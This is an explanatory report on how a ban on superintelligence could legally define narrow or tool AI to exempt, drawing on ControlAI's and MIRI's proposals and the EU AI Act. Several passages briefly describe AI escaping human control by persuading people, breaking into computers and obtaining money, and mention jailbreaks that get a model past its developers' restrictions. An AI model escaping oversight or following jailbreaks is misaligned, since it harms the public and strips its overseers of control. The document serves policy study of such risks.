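# Legal definitions of narrow and tool AI exempt from a ban on superintelligence

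## Why a ban on superintelligence needs a definition of what stays legal

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It does not exist yet, but several AI companies say they aim to build it. Since 2024, researchers and campaign groups have published detailed plans to ban it through national law, a treaty or both. They fear that people would lose control of such a system and that human extinction could follow.

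None of the plans would forbid AI altogether. Their backers promise that AI for medicine, science and transport will stay available, which requires an exemption, or carve-out, that keeps a class of AI legal under the general prohibition. This class is often called narrow AI, meaning AI that is competent in one domain or a few, or tool AI, meaning AI that stays under human direction. A statute needs a more exact definition than either, because a company has to know before training a model whether it is allowed to, and a court has to be able to determine afterwards whether the company broke the law.

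### The drafting problem

A law that banned superintelligence and allowed everything else would fail, because nobody can tell, when the law has to act, whether a model will be superintelligent. Modern AI models are neural networks, made up of billions or trillions of numbers that an automated process adjusts until the network scores well on a training task. Engineers choose the data, the score and the amount of computation, but they do not write the resulting abilities themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the field has no reliable way to predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes rough trends called "scaling laws", measured regularities that connect the computation put into a model with how capable it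 becomes. These trends support a forecast that the next model will be better overall, but they give a regulator little help in predicting whether it will be able to break into a bank's network.

Scher and colleagues argue that regulators would act too late if they instead waited to test each model once it existed. They say that after someone has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm when run, limits on training no longer suffice, and governments must also police what people run on their computers, which takes far more invasive controls. The tests are also weak. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, described the methods for measuring a finished system's competence as "incredibly limited" when it launched its plan in 2024.

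Drafters therefore fall back on proxies, which are measurable features that stand in for the danger itself. These include the amount of computation used to train a system, the field in which it works, the range of tasks it can do, how much it does without human approval, and whether it helps to build other AI.

A speed limit is a proxy for the danger of a crash that hurts someone, which police can't measure in advance. A limit of 50 km/h is over-inclusive on an empty road at dawn, because it forbids faster driving that would harm nobody. In thick fog it is under-inclusive, because it permits driving at 48 km/h, which may kill someone. Legislators accept both errors because drivers can know the limit beforehand and a camera can check their speed. They address the worst cases with an offence of careless driving and an exception for ambulances.

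Traffic authorities, however, can adjust a speed limit after years of accident figures. Those who want to ban superintelligence believe that if the law forbids too little, the first serious failure could leave no chance to correct it, so they lean towards forbidding too much. Scher and colleagues recommend a conservative training threshold because, they say, nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and setting the threshold too high would do great harm.

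That choice also has drawbacks. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog essay sympathetic to slowing AI down, argues that preventing technological progress has historically been one of the worst possible bets, leading to poverty and avoidable death among other results. The essay also warns that restrictive agreements tend not to last. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia held for decades before they lapsed in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years by the essay's count. A ban that forbids many harmless things makes enemies, and if it collapses, it no longer forbids anything. starship006 (2024), a blogger reviewing ControlAI's plan, raised a similar worry about domestic support, arguing that the plan's conditions would be costly and the measures to meet them unpopular. Even a committed supporter of a ban therefore has a reason to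 exempt harmless systems.

The breadth of a definition also affects enforcement. Buteau argues in *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that a wide definition of "AI research" covers so much ordinary software, mathematics and chip design that inspectors cannot keep up, while a narrow one is easy to evade. Proxies such as computation also become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year, so a compute threshold that separates safe from dangerous models when a treaty enters into force will soon stop doing so unless someone updates it.

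### Two ways to build an exemption

A targeted ban forbids a defined class of AI systems and leaves the rest legal, so it needs no list of permitted systems. For example, ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the United States government, includes a clause that AI must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks. Software that reads X-rays falls outside this clause and therefore needs no explicit exemption.

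A general ban with exceptions instead forbids a broad category and then lists what people may do. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues takes this approach to medium-sized training runs, requiring developers to get approval and inspectors to check that the runs use only approved methods, such as those on a whitelist.

Every definition has gaps, and the choice between a targeted ban and a general ban with exceptions determines who bears the harm from them. Under a targeted ban, a dangerous system that nobody thought to describe stays legal until the legislature acts. The public bears the risk in the meantime, and the developer using the gap, the only party certain to know about it, has no reason to report it. A general ban with exceptions instead prohibits harmless systems that are missing from the list, which hurts their developers and the patients or customers who would have used them.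 These gaps should come to light sooner, because a company that cannot sell its product will complain. But a university group without lawyers may give up, and nobody will complain about losing a treatment that was never developed, so over time the list is likely to suit the firms that lobbied for their entries.

Suppose a hospital laboratory devises a new method for training a model that reads mammograms, and the training run is medium-sized. The laboratory could start tomorrow under a targeted ban on superhuman general AI, but not under a whitelist of methods, which would exclude any new method regardless of its purpose. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors treat novel methods in medium-sized runs as evidence of forbidden research. They also promise exemptions for safe, application-specific AI, so whether the laboratory could proceed would depend on how the exemption is worded and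 which clause takes precedence.

Real proposals mix the two structures. ControlAI's submission contains both the flat prohibition just described and a rule against "unbounded" AI, meaning systems for which the developer cannot make a robust case that they will stay predictable and controllable. Under the second rule, the developer must earn permission by making that case. The draft treaty's rules depend on the number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and requires neither below 10^22.

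### The main proposals

ControlAI published "A Narrow Path" in October 2024. The plan calls for countries to immediately pass laws preventing superintelligence for 20 years, then build international institutions to keep rivalry between states from undoing those laws. According to starship006, its policies must secure four conditions: no AI that improves AI, no AI able to break out of its environment, no unbounded AI, and a limit on general intelligence that keeps systems below superhuman level at general tasks. "A Narrow Path" promises a later phase of powerful AI under human control that would end disease and extreme poverty and provide almost limitless energy. In its March 2025 submission, ControlAI also promises nearer-term benefits, saying that many present and future kinds of AI would remain safe to build, with uses from cancer research to national security.

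Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published *Keep the Future Human* on 5 March 2025. He wants to "close the gates" to artificial general intelligence (AGI) as well as superintelligence. He defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence at levels that match or exceed the best humans. He proposes hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, backed by liability rules. Anyone who builds or runs a highly general, capable and autonomous system would be strictly liable for the harm it does, meaning liable without proof of fault, while developers of more limited systems would have a safe harbour from that liability. Aguirre promises that tool AI will transform medicine, research and education and make human experts more effective instead of replacing them.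 He leaves open the possibility that humanity might choose to build more independent systems once it knows how to do so safely.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) followed in November 2025. MIRI is a nonprofit that has long argued that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and as many other states as possible would join. It forbids large training runs, as well as research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement impossible to verify. Scher and colleagues intend the halt to begin before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, and to last until researchers know how to make such systems reliably pursue human aims, which may take decades. Until then people could keep using today's AI, and the coalition would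 write explicit carve-outs for uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks, including lost benefits from more capable AI, the end of the American lead, costs to industry and financial markets, and some risk of authoritarian abuse.

A fourth plan, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, appeared in July 2026. Known by its subtitle "Plan A", it is a year-by-year scenario presented as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Plan A would delay superintelligence to 2040 but not ban it permanently. Its central prohibition, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, applies to rapid "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems take over AI research and speed it up. Companies could still train models and sell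 them to businesses, in monitored data centres and under a limit on capabilities. Astral Codex Ten describes this limit as a moving ceiling that the United States and China raise together.

The ceiling at any moment appears to be set by negotiation. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes an episode from the scenario, set in 2031, in which a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not. After bargaining and threats, the two presidents agree on a ban and leave the details to their regulators. The general principle is that a practice becomes illegal everywhere once a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, agree that it is unsafe. The essay objects that international agreements exist to narrow such bargaining in advance. One of the plan's authors replied that the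 group had debated how much structure to impose, and that deciding case by case would still be much better than the present situation.

Case-by-case decisions let negotiators respond to a discovery that no drafter foresaw, but they are less useful to a company that wants to know today what it may build in three years. The plan leaves each country to regulate its own companies, as 80,000 Hours explains, so national regulators would have to define permitted AI, and they would face the same choice of proxies.

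None of the four plans is law. ControlAI, a campaign group, has gone furthest towards legislation. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, which it published, mentions draft bills for the United Kingdom and the United States. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and Plan A puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 percent. The European Union's AI Act is law, but it regulates AI without prohibiting superintelligence. It is useful to drafters mainly as a source of wording that legislators have already accepted.

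### Narrow AI and tool AI

A "narrow" AI is limited in how many different tasks it can do or learn to do, while a "tool" AI is limited in how far it chooses and carries out steps without human approval. Campaigners often use the two words as if they meant the same. ControlAI, for instance, applies both to the kinds of AI it considers safe to build.

Two examples from *Keep the Future Human* show the difference between narrow AI and tool AI. A bot that bids in online auctions is narrow, since it can do nothing else, but it acts without anyone approving each bid. A small language model isn't narrow, since it can discuss almost any subject, though not very well, but it does nothing until somebody types a question. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, is both narrow and easy to control.

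Aguirre uses "tool AI" more broadly, for any system that does not combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. The auction bot therefore counts as tool AI even though no human directs its bids. He says systems with two of the three properties carry more risk and need serious effort to manage. He compares them to a chainsaw, which is dangerous but still a tool, rather than a pet tiger.

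The difference affects which systems a drafter's exemption would keep legal. MIRI's draft states that self-driving cars will stay legal, and a self-driving car is narrow but steers without step-by-step human direction. If the statute exempts only AI under such direction, the car is banned. If it exempts only narrow AI, the car stays legal, but a small language model is banned even though it is far too weak to threaten anyone. Exempting AI that is either narrow or under human direction would keep both legal, but it would also allow a far more capable general model, provided that it waits for instructions.

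### Eight test systems

A definition can look sensible in the abstract and give absurd results on a particular product, so it helps to try every definition on the same cases. Here the difference between a model and a system matters. A model is the trained network alone. A system is the model together with its software, tools, permissions and instructions. The same model can power a harmless system and a dangerous one, and a definition has to specify which of the two it regulates. These eight cases cover most of the hard ground:

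- **A protein-structure predictor**, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, computes the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, and is the standard example of beneficial narrow AI.
- **A large genome model**, such as the Arc Institute's Evo 2, learns from the DNA of many species and can compose new sequences; its subject is narrow, but its training took computation on the scale of a large language model's.
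- **A self-driving car** does one job, in public, with nobody approving each manoeuvre.
- **A customer-service chatbot built on a frontier model** answers questions about parcels and refunds, while the model underneath is among the most capable general models of its day.
- **A coding agent** writes, runs and repairs software over many steps by means of a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it plan and call tools.
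- **A mathematical theorem prover** searches for proofs that a separate program can check line by line.
- **AlphaEvolve**, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, searches for better algorithms by having language models propose changes to a program and keeping those that score well in automatic tests; its finds include faster code for training Google's own models.
- **A small general model distilled from a large one** learned from the larger model's outputs, and so has much of its teacher's breadth at a fraction of the size and computation.

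## Exempting AI by domain or intended purpose

The most familiar way to write an exemption is to name what the permitted AI is for. A statute could, for instance, allow AI for medicine, transport and scientific research and leave everything else under the prohibition. Legislators and voters know roughly what "medical AI" and "self-driving cars" mean, but few could explain a limit on arithmetic steps. Most of the benefits that supporters of a ban promise, such as new drugs or cheaper energy, also fall within particular sectors, so a list of exempt sectors would write that promise into law.

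A purpose test can also be applied before training, when developers cannot know how capable a model will become but can state in writing what they want it for. Agencies that approve medicines and vehicles already judge products by their intended use, and they could do much of the work of applying the test.

Nuclear law already grants permission by purpose. As Scher and colleagues point out, a country without nuclear weapons may have nuclear materials and facilities only if the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect them and make sure that their use is peaceful. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty borrows from this arrangement. But the agency's inspectors monitor physical material, using cameras and more than 23,000 seals. A trained model is a file of numbers, and inspecting the file will not reveal what its owner plans to do with it.

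### The two exemptions in MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues need exemptions partly because they define AI as any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action. They concede that this may be too broad, because the definition should not cover obviously safe software such as spellcheckers. Two articles of the draft permit AI by domain, in different ways.

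Article IV(4) lets the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's expert agency, authorise carve-outs from the treaty's training rules for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and any other activity that the agency's Director-General considers safe. A carve-out can give medium-sized training runs a presumption of approval, and can allow runs above the treaty's training cap if the agency oversees them.

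Nobody has a right to such a carve-out. The article's only test of safety is the Director-General's judgement, and each member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can veto the decision. A car company that wanted to exceed the cap would therefore have to persuade the Director-General and avoid a veto from either government. Either could block a carve-out that mainly helped the other's industry. If the company trained beyond the cap without authorisation, it would be presumed to be pursuing superintelligence.

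Paragraph 2 of Article VIII permits and encourages application-specific research and development that does not advance general cognitive capabilities. Its examples include medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks. Research that fits this description needs no approval, though the agency's Research Controls division can interpret the boundary and answer questions about it. The treaty also allows auditors from the United States and China to be embedded in projects that are hard to distinguish from forbidden research.

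Article VIII is not quite consistent. Paragraph 1 leaves application-specific research unrestricted if it does not advance general capabilities "toward ASI levels", but paragraph 2 omits those last words. Suppose a team improves how a model reads doctors' notes, and the model also becomes slightly better at reading everything else. The project probably satisfies paragraph 1, since the gain is small and the model remains far from superintelligence, but it fails paragraph 2, which has no exception for small gains. Most useful work on language will have some such side effect, so negotiators would have to settle which version they meant.

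The two articles can also treat the same project differently. Article VIII(2) permits the hospital laboratory's research on its new training method because reading mammograms is a specific application. But the whitelist keeps the method out of medium-sized runs, and Article IV(4) offers a presumption of approval without mentioning the whitelist. The laboratory could study its method on paper and test it in small runs, but it could not safely assume that it may train the full model until the agency listed the method or wrote a carve-out waiving the list. If the drafters want application-specific AI to stay legal in practice, they should extend the research permission to the training that the research requires.

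### What the EU AI Act means by "narrow"

The European Union has already enacted an exception based on narrow use. Its AI Act classifies AI systems as "high-risk" if they are intended for certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, these systems face the Act's strictest rules on design, compliance and monitoring.

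Article 6(3) lets some listed systems out of the high-risk class if they do not pose a significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, sets out four ways to qualify:

- The system performs a "narrow procedural task".
- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it.
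- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

One of the four is enough, but a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

Whether a system qualifies depends on its intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". The provider is the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. The definition includes the context and conditions of use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* (CEE Legal Matters) traces the idea to EU product safety law, where a regulator asks for what purpose a manufacturer is selling a product.

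"Narrow" in Article 6(3) of the AI Act describes the task, not the abilities of the AI that performs it. If using AI only to file job applications by department counts as a narrow procedural task, it counts whether the employer uses a simple sorting program or the most capable general model on the market. This makes sense in the AI Act, which aims here to protect applicants from unfair decisions, because filing an application decides very little. In a ban on superintelligence, the same words would exempt a system of any capability as long as it was used for clerical work.

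The consequences of wrongly claiming an exemption also differ. A company that wrongly relies on Article 6(3) escapes some duties until a regulator notices, and the regulator can then impose them. The European Commission may add to the Act's four conditions, and must delete one, when concrete and reliable evidence supports the change. Supporters of a superintelligence ban fear that such evidence would arrive too late. Scher and colleagues would therefore let the Director-General change the boundary of forbidden research immediately when waiting would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it.

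Nobody yet knows how well the European exception works. The rules for the listed uses will not apply until December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), and the guidelines are not binding.

### A list of domains on the eight test systems

If a ban exempted "AI intended for medicine, scientific research or transport" with no other condition, it would apply to the eight test systems as follows.

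| System | Exempt? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Yes | People could still misuse it |
| Large genome model | Yes | The exemption ignores the scale of its training and its ability to compose DNA |
| Self-driving car | Yes | None, if the exemption covers only the driving system |
| Customer-service chatbot | No | Adding "retail" to the list might exempt the frontier model underneath |
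| Coding agent | No | Adding "software" would exempt software that builds AI |
| Mathematical theorem prover | Probably | A court must decide whether mathematics is a science |
| AlphaEvolve | Probably | Its scientific discoveries include faster ways to train AI |
| Small distilled general model | No | It is harmless but has no particular domain |

The list works well for the car and the protein predictor, and it requires no measurement. But it wrongly bans some systems and wrongly exempts others. The small general model is illegal because nobody designed it for one sector, yet its developer could probably make it legal by selling it as a tool for summarising medical records.

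### Letting the developer declare the purpose

Developers can easily relabel a product under a purpose test because they supply most of the evidence. A company decides for itself whether its system qualifies under Article 6(3) of the AI Act. The Act's text prior to a July 2026 amendment required the company to document its reasoning before selling the system, register the system, and give the documents to national authorities on request.

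Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a company does not escape the rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples, marketing or general presentation promote those uses. If the company presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently limit it, regulators will treat high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Requiring a human to take part does not by itself make a system low-risk, as the legal blog Data Protection Report explains in *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026).

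A ban on superintelligence could apply this rule in reverse. The AI Act imposes extra duties on systems with sensitive purposes, so companies have a reason to describe their products modestly. A ban that exempted domains such as medicine would instead give every developer a reason to claim an exempt purpose. The law could therefore withdraw the exemption from any company that calls its model medical in a filing to the regulator but tells investors that the model can do any office job.

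But the rule depends on public statements. Product safety law can use them because products come with instructions and advertising. A company that trains a powerful model for its own use doesn't have to advertise it, and the danger that worries supporters of a ban could arise before the model is for sale. So regulators would need evidence from the training itself.

MIRI's draft would require a developer planning a training run above the monitoring threshold to report it beforehand and give the agency's staff supervised access to all the training code and data. Inspectors could then check the model's stated purpose against the data instead of relying on the developer's promise. If a model is supposed to read mammograms but its training data are a large share of the public internet, inspectors would have reason to question that purpose. The inspection would not settle every case, since a company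 can give a good medical reason for training on a wide range of text.

### Domains as wide as science

Some domains are too broad to separate narrow AI from general AI. Article VIII(1) of MIRI's draft lists "scientific discovery" as a specific application, alongside medical diagnosis and industrial automation. A system that could make discoveries across the sciences would have to read papers, form hypotheses, write programs and plan experiments in many unrelated fields. Such a system would be close to the general AI that the treaty is meant to prevent. AI research is also a science, so the category includes work on better AI.

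An exemption for software has the same defect, because the programs used to train AI models are software. An exemption for medicine looks safer, but its safety depends on how much of medicine it covers. A model that reads mammograms does one task, while one that could replace a hospital's staff would need most of the abilities of a general system, because it would have to diagnose patients, talk to their families, negotiate with suppliers and manage a budget.

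Domains also overlap. Article VIII encourages materials science but restricts advances in making AI chips. A model that searches for better semiconductor materials falls into both categories, and the treaty does not give either one priority, so the Research Controls division would have to choose.

Article VIII of Scher and colleagues' treaty names domains, but both of its paragraphs protect application-specific research only if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. A universal scientist should therefore fail to qualify, however its developer describes it. The exemption depends almost entirely on this condition, and the domains serve mainly as illustrations. Yet the treaty's twenty definitions do not include "general cognitive capabilities" or "application-specific". The treaty specifies exactly how to count the computing capacity of a group of chips, but provides no measure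 of how general a model may become.

Drafters could instead exempt tasks, such as "detecting tumours in X-ray images" or "steering a road vehicle". Task descriptions leave less room for a general system, and an inspector can compare them with what the product does. But there are thousands of useful tasks, so the list would always miss some. A product for an unlisted task would need an amendment or an agency that could add entries quickly. Either would bring back the discretion and lobbying that a list of domains seemed to avoid.

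### Putting a permitted model to another use

A developer can honestly state a model's intended purpose, get an exemption, and decide a year later to use the model for something else. It can also sell the model to someone with other plans. How much this matters depends on whether the model can do anything outside its official domain, which depends on how the developer built it.

Developers commonly build specialised models in one of two ways. They train the model on domain data from the start, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold and protein data, or they adapt a general model, as Google did when it turned the language model PaLM into Med-PaLM, which answers medical questions. Proposals for regulation often assume the second method. In *AI Regulation*, Shahar Avin's blueprint for licensing advanced models, developers first train a model for broad competence, with outside evaluation as it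 grows. They then identify useful domains, submit a plan for specialised training to an external auditor and carry it out. Development stops if the specialised model behaves in perverse or unexpected ways. MIRI's draft assumes a similar order when it defines pre-training as the stage before adaptation to a task or domain.

When developers build a specialised model from a general one, the general model has to exist first, and the law has to permit or forbid it on grounds other than the specialised model's exemption. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models. They estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed cap and had openly released the weights of many. Developers could adapt these models within a separate, lower limit on further training, so medical AI could keep improving for some time while large new general models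 stayed illegal.

How easily a user can remove the restriction depends on what holds it in place:

- **A statement of purpose.** There is nothing technical to remove. The user simply asks for something else.
- **Instructions to the model.** Users can often get round them. Scher and colleagues describe it as relatively easy to craft inputs, known as jailbreaks, that make leading models produce what their developers try to prevent.
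- **Specialised training of a general model.** Someone who holds the weights can train the model again. The specialised training may have weakened its other abilities, but inspectors cannot read the weights to confirm that they are gone.
- **Training on narrow data alone.** The model never acquired the other abilities, so there is no hidden general system to recover. Turning a protein predictor into a lawyer would mean building a new model.

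Retraining poses a particular problem for Article IV(4), because the article permits training runs but does not itself regulate what happens to the model afterwards. Suppose a company gets a carve-out for a very large medical model. The treaty counts fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, as a training run, and Article IV(3) allows anyone to conduct training runs below the monitoring threshold without approval. That threshold is one hundredth of the treaty's cap. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, could reach it in about a week. That might be enough training to move a broadly trained medical model into another field. If the model had kept its general abilities, it might not need any more training.

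Inspectors would have trouble noticing the change. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. An exemption would therefore need conditions that last as long as the model does. The agency could require the owner to keep the weights in a monitored facility, ask permission before any retraining, and use the model only for the approved task. Article IV(4) allows such conditions but does not require them.

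According to the draft guidelines, Article 25(1) of the EU AI Act can place the duties of a provider on a business that changes an existing system's intended purpose and thereby makes it high-risk. This is fair to the original developer, who may have had no part in the change. It protects less well against superintelligence, because duties that begin when someone repurposes a model don't prevent them from doing so.

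### The customer-service chatbot

A chatbot can look like a narrow product even when only instructions keep the general model behind it within its domain. For example, a parcel company might rent access to a frontier model, connect it to the order database, and instruct it to discuss deliveries and refunds. The model can still write programs and explain organic chemistry, and a customer who finds the right wording may get it to do so.

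A ban that exempts "customer-service AI" needs to specify what the exemption covers. If it covers the model itself, a developer could train a system of any capability as long as one company used it for customer service, such as answering questions about refunds. The same model would then be available for every other purpose, so any developer with such a customer could avoid the ban.

Now suppose that the exemption covers only the system the parcel company has built with the model. The company may operate its chatbot, but the model's developer must still comply with the ban. If the frontier model is illegal, the company must use an older or smaller one. Its customers would probably notice little difference, because finding a parcel does not require the most capable model.

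According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Even if the parcel company puts a model to a modest use, the developer still has its own obligations for the model. A ban should expressly make the same distinction, since "AI" by itself could mean either a system or a model.

Even then, an exempt system is only as narrow as the controls around it. The parcel company could strengthen them by putting limits in ordinary software, which the model cannot override. The database could release only the records of the customer who has logged in, and a separate filter could discard replies unrelated to parcels. A customer who got past the instructions could not then make the chatbot open other accounts or operate other programs. But a filter can miss some replies, and if the model can produce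 dangerous information, one missed reply may be enough to do harm. Exempting the system is reasonable when the underlying model would be acceptable without its instructions.

### Narrow systems that people can misuse

A protein-structure predictor is more reliably confined to its domain than the chatbot, because it has no wider abilities for instructions to hide. It also has no way to resist its operators or seize control of anything, so exempting it from a ban on superintelligence is easy to justify.

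The protein structure predictor can still help someone who wants to do harm. Drug designers use the shape of a protein to work out what will bind to it and how to change its effects, and in principle someone studying a toxin could do the same. But making and using a biological weapon also takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill. The large genome model raises a more direct concern because it can propose new sequences. In both cases the danger comes from how a person uses the tool, so making the tool narrow does not remove it.

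MIRI's two exemptions treat this danger differently. Article IV(4) requires the Director-General to deem an activity safe, and it does not limit "safe" to the risk of superintelligence. The agency could therefore refuse to exempt a biology model because terrorists might use it. Article VIII(2) has no safety test. It encourages drug discovery so long as the research does not advance general cognitive capabilities, so research that could help someone make a weapon might still qualify. Scher and colleagues argue that halting AI development would also reduce misuse, including the development of biological weapons. Exemptions for biology give up part of that benefit, and other laws would have to make up for it.

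A superintelligence ban could exempt a system from the ban alone and leave other laws in place. A protein predictor would then remain subject to biosecurity rules, and a self-driving car would still have to pass the tests for road vehicles. The EU AI Act already works this way. A customer-service chatbot may fall outside the high-risk class, but since August 2026 its provider has had to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* explains. The European Commission likewise warns in its draft guidelines that classifying a system does not make every use of it lawful.

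## Exempting AI that lacks generality

A drafter who distrusts developers' stated purposes can instead base an exemption on how many different things an AI can do. MIRI's draft treaty uses this idea to protect research that does not advance "general cognitive capabilities", but it gives no way to measure them. With a workable measure, a ban could exempt every AI below a certain breadth, and relabelling a general chatbot as a medical product would not make it exempt.

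Supporters of a ban care about breadth because an AI would need many different abilities to escape human control. It would have to persuade people, break into computers, obtain money and anticipate what its operators might do. A Go program can do none of this, however well it plays, and its owner can always switch it off.

In the executive summary of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre describes generality as "broad scope and adaptability". He argues that humans are much more effective than present software because they combine generality with autonomy and intelligence. In his account, breadth by itself does little harm, so a ban based on generality alone would have to set a minimum level of competence to exempt small language models.

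*Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, a research project at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, treats the link between generality and risk as an open question. It contrasts a machine translation system with a home assistant that takes on more and more daily tasks. But even a translation system is fairly general, because it has to handle contracts, recipes and jokes. Generality comes in degrees, so legislators would have to choose a cut-off somewhere between a translation system and an AI that can do any office job.

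### Tasks, learning and training data

A law could measure an AI's generality by the tasks it performs now, the tasks it could learn with little extra training, or the range of subjects in its training data. The same system can be narrow by one of these measures and general by another.

The most natural approach is to count the tasks an AI can do now, since an inspector can test it on a set of problems. But the statute would need a fixed list of tasks, because a company seeking an exemption would count related tasks as one and a suspicious regulator would count them separately. For example, finding a lump in a mammogram, measuring it and comparing it with last year's image could be one task or three. An inspector can also miss an ability by not asking for it in the right way.

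The tasks an AI performs now also reveal little about what it could soon become. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, distinguishes competence from the ability to learn. Infants lack adult skills, yet people consider them intelligent because they can acquire those skills. Drexler likewise calls a system superintelligent if it learns better than any human, even before it has learned anything. A law that considered only present tasks would exempt such a system at that stage.

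A regulator could count learnable tasks by giving a copy of the model a fixed amount of training on a set of unfamiliar tasks and seeing how many it masters. The result would depend on the amount of training, because almost any network can learn something new with enough of it. The statute would also have to specify whether it means the model or the method that produced it, because a fairly general method can produce narrow models. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi with one algorithm, but each game took a separate training run, and the network trained on chess could not play Go.

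Breadth of data has the advantage that inspectors can check it before training begins. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, ControlAI's founder suggests that a developer could leave all chemistry out of a general model's training data to show that the model cannot discuss it, provided the model has not worked the subject out from its other material.

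That condition is easier to meet for some kinds of knowledge than others. Drexler points out that a system cannot work out the vocabulary of a language it has not been exposed to, because words are historical accidents. He says it may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much informal knowledge about the world a system can infer. Chemistry falls somewhere between the two. A model trained without chemistry textbooks might still learn a good deal of chemistry from cookbooks, medical texts and crime novels.

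Broad training data can make a narrow system seem general. A spam filter, for example, may learn from emails on every subject but only sort messages.

The three counts give these results for the test systems:

| System | Tasks performed now | Tasks it could quickly learn | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
| Large genome model | Narrow | Broad within biology | Only DNA, but from many species |
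| Self-driving car | Narrow | Usually narrow | Narrow, unless it uses a general vision and language model |
| Customer-service chatbot | Narrow as a system, general as a model | General | General |
| Coding agent | Disputed, since every field uses software | General | General |
| Mathematical theorem prover | Narrow | Depends on how developers built it | Depends on how developers built it |
| AlphaEvolve | Disputed, since it takes any problem with an automatic score | General, because of its language models | General |
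| Small distilled general model | General | General | General |

The small distilled model fails every count although it is probably the weakest general system on the list.

Aguirre touches on all three ideas in the definition he wrote for his liability rules. Keep the Future Human calls AI narrow if it has a "fixed and quite limited scope of tasks and operations" for which its developers specifically designed and trained it. "Fixed" could exclude a system that readily learns new tasks, and the reference to training excludes a general model that a company has merely instructed to do one job. But "quite limited" leaves the cut-off to a judge. This vagueness is tolerable in a liability rule, where a developer who guesses wrong loses a safe harbour and faces stricter liability, but under a ban the same mistake would make the model illegal.

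### "Significant generality" in the EU AI Act

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however the provider puts it on the market, and can form part of a variety of other systems or applications. The definition excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before release. A superintelligence ban could not copy this exception, because the ban's supporters fear what a model might do before its release.

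The article sets no number for "significant" or "wide range". In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with an indicative criterion, under which a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The criterion uses computation as a proxy for the scale of training and type of output as a proxy for breadth. A model that produces language can potentially answer questions on any subject, unlike one that produces only wind speeds.

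The criterion is a starting assumption that a model's actual range of tasks can override. The guidelines give the example of a large model trained only to transcribe speech. It generates text and exceeds the compute threshold, but it falls outside the definition if it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks. A model of similar size that simulates the weather also falls outside. Conversely, a model that doesn't meet the criterion can still count as general-purpose if it displays significant generality.

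If a ban adopted this definition and exempted everything outside it, the large genome model would probably stay legal. Its training took far more than 10^23 FLOP, but it generates DNA sequences, which are not language in the ordinary sense. The frontier model behind the customer-service chatbot would be illegal. The small distilled model's training compute might fall below 10^23 FLOP, but its developer could not be sure of an exemption, because the regulator could still find that the model performs a wide range of tasks.

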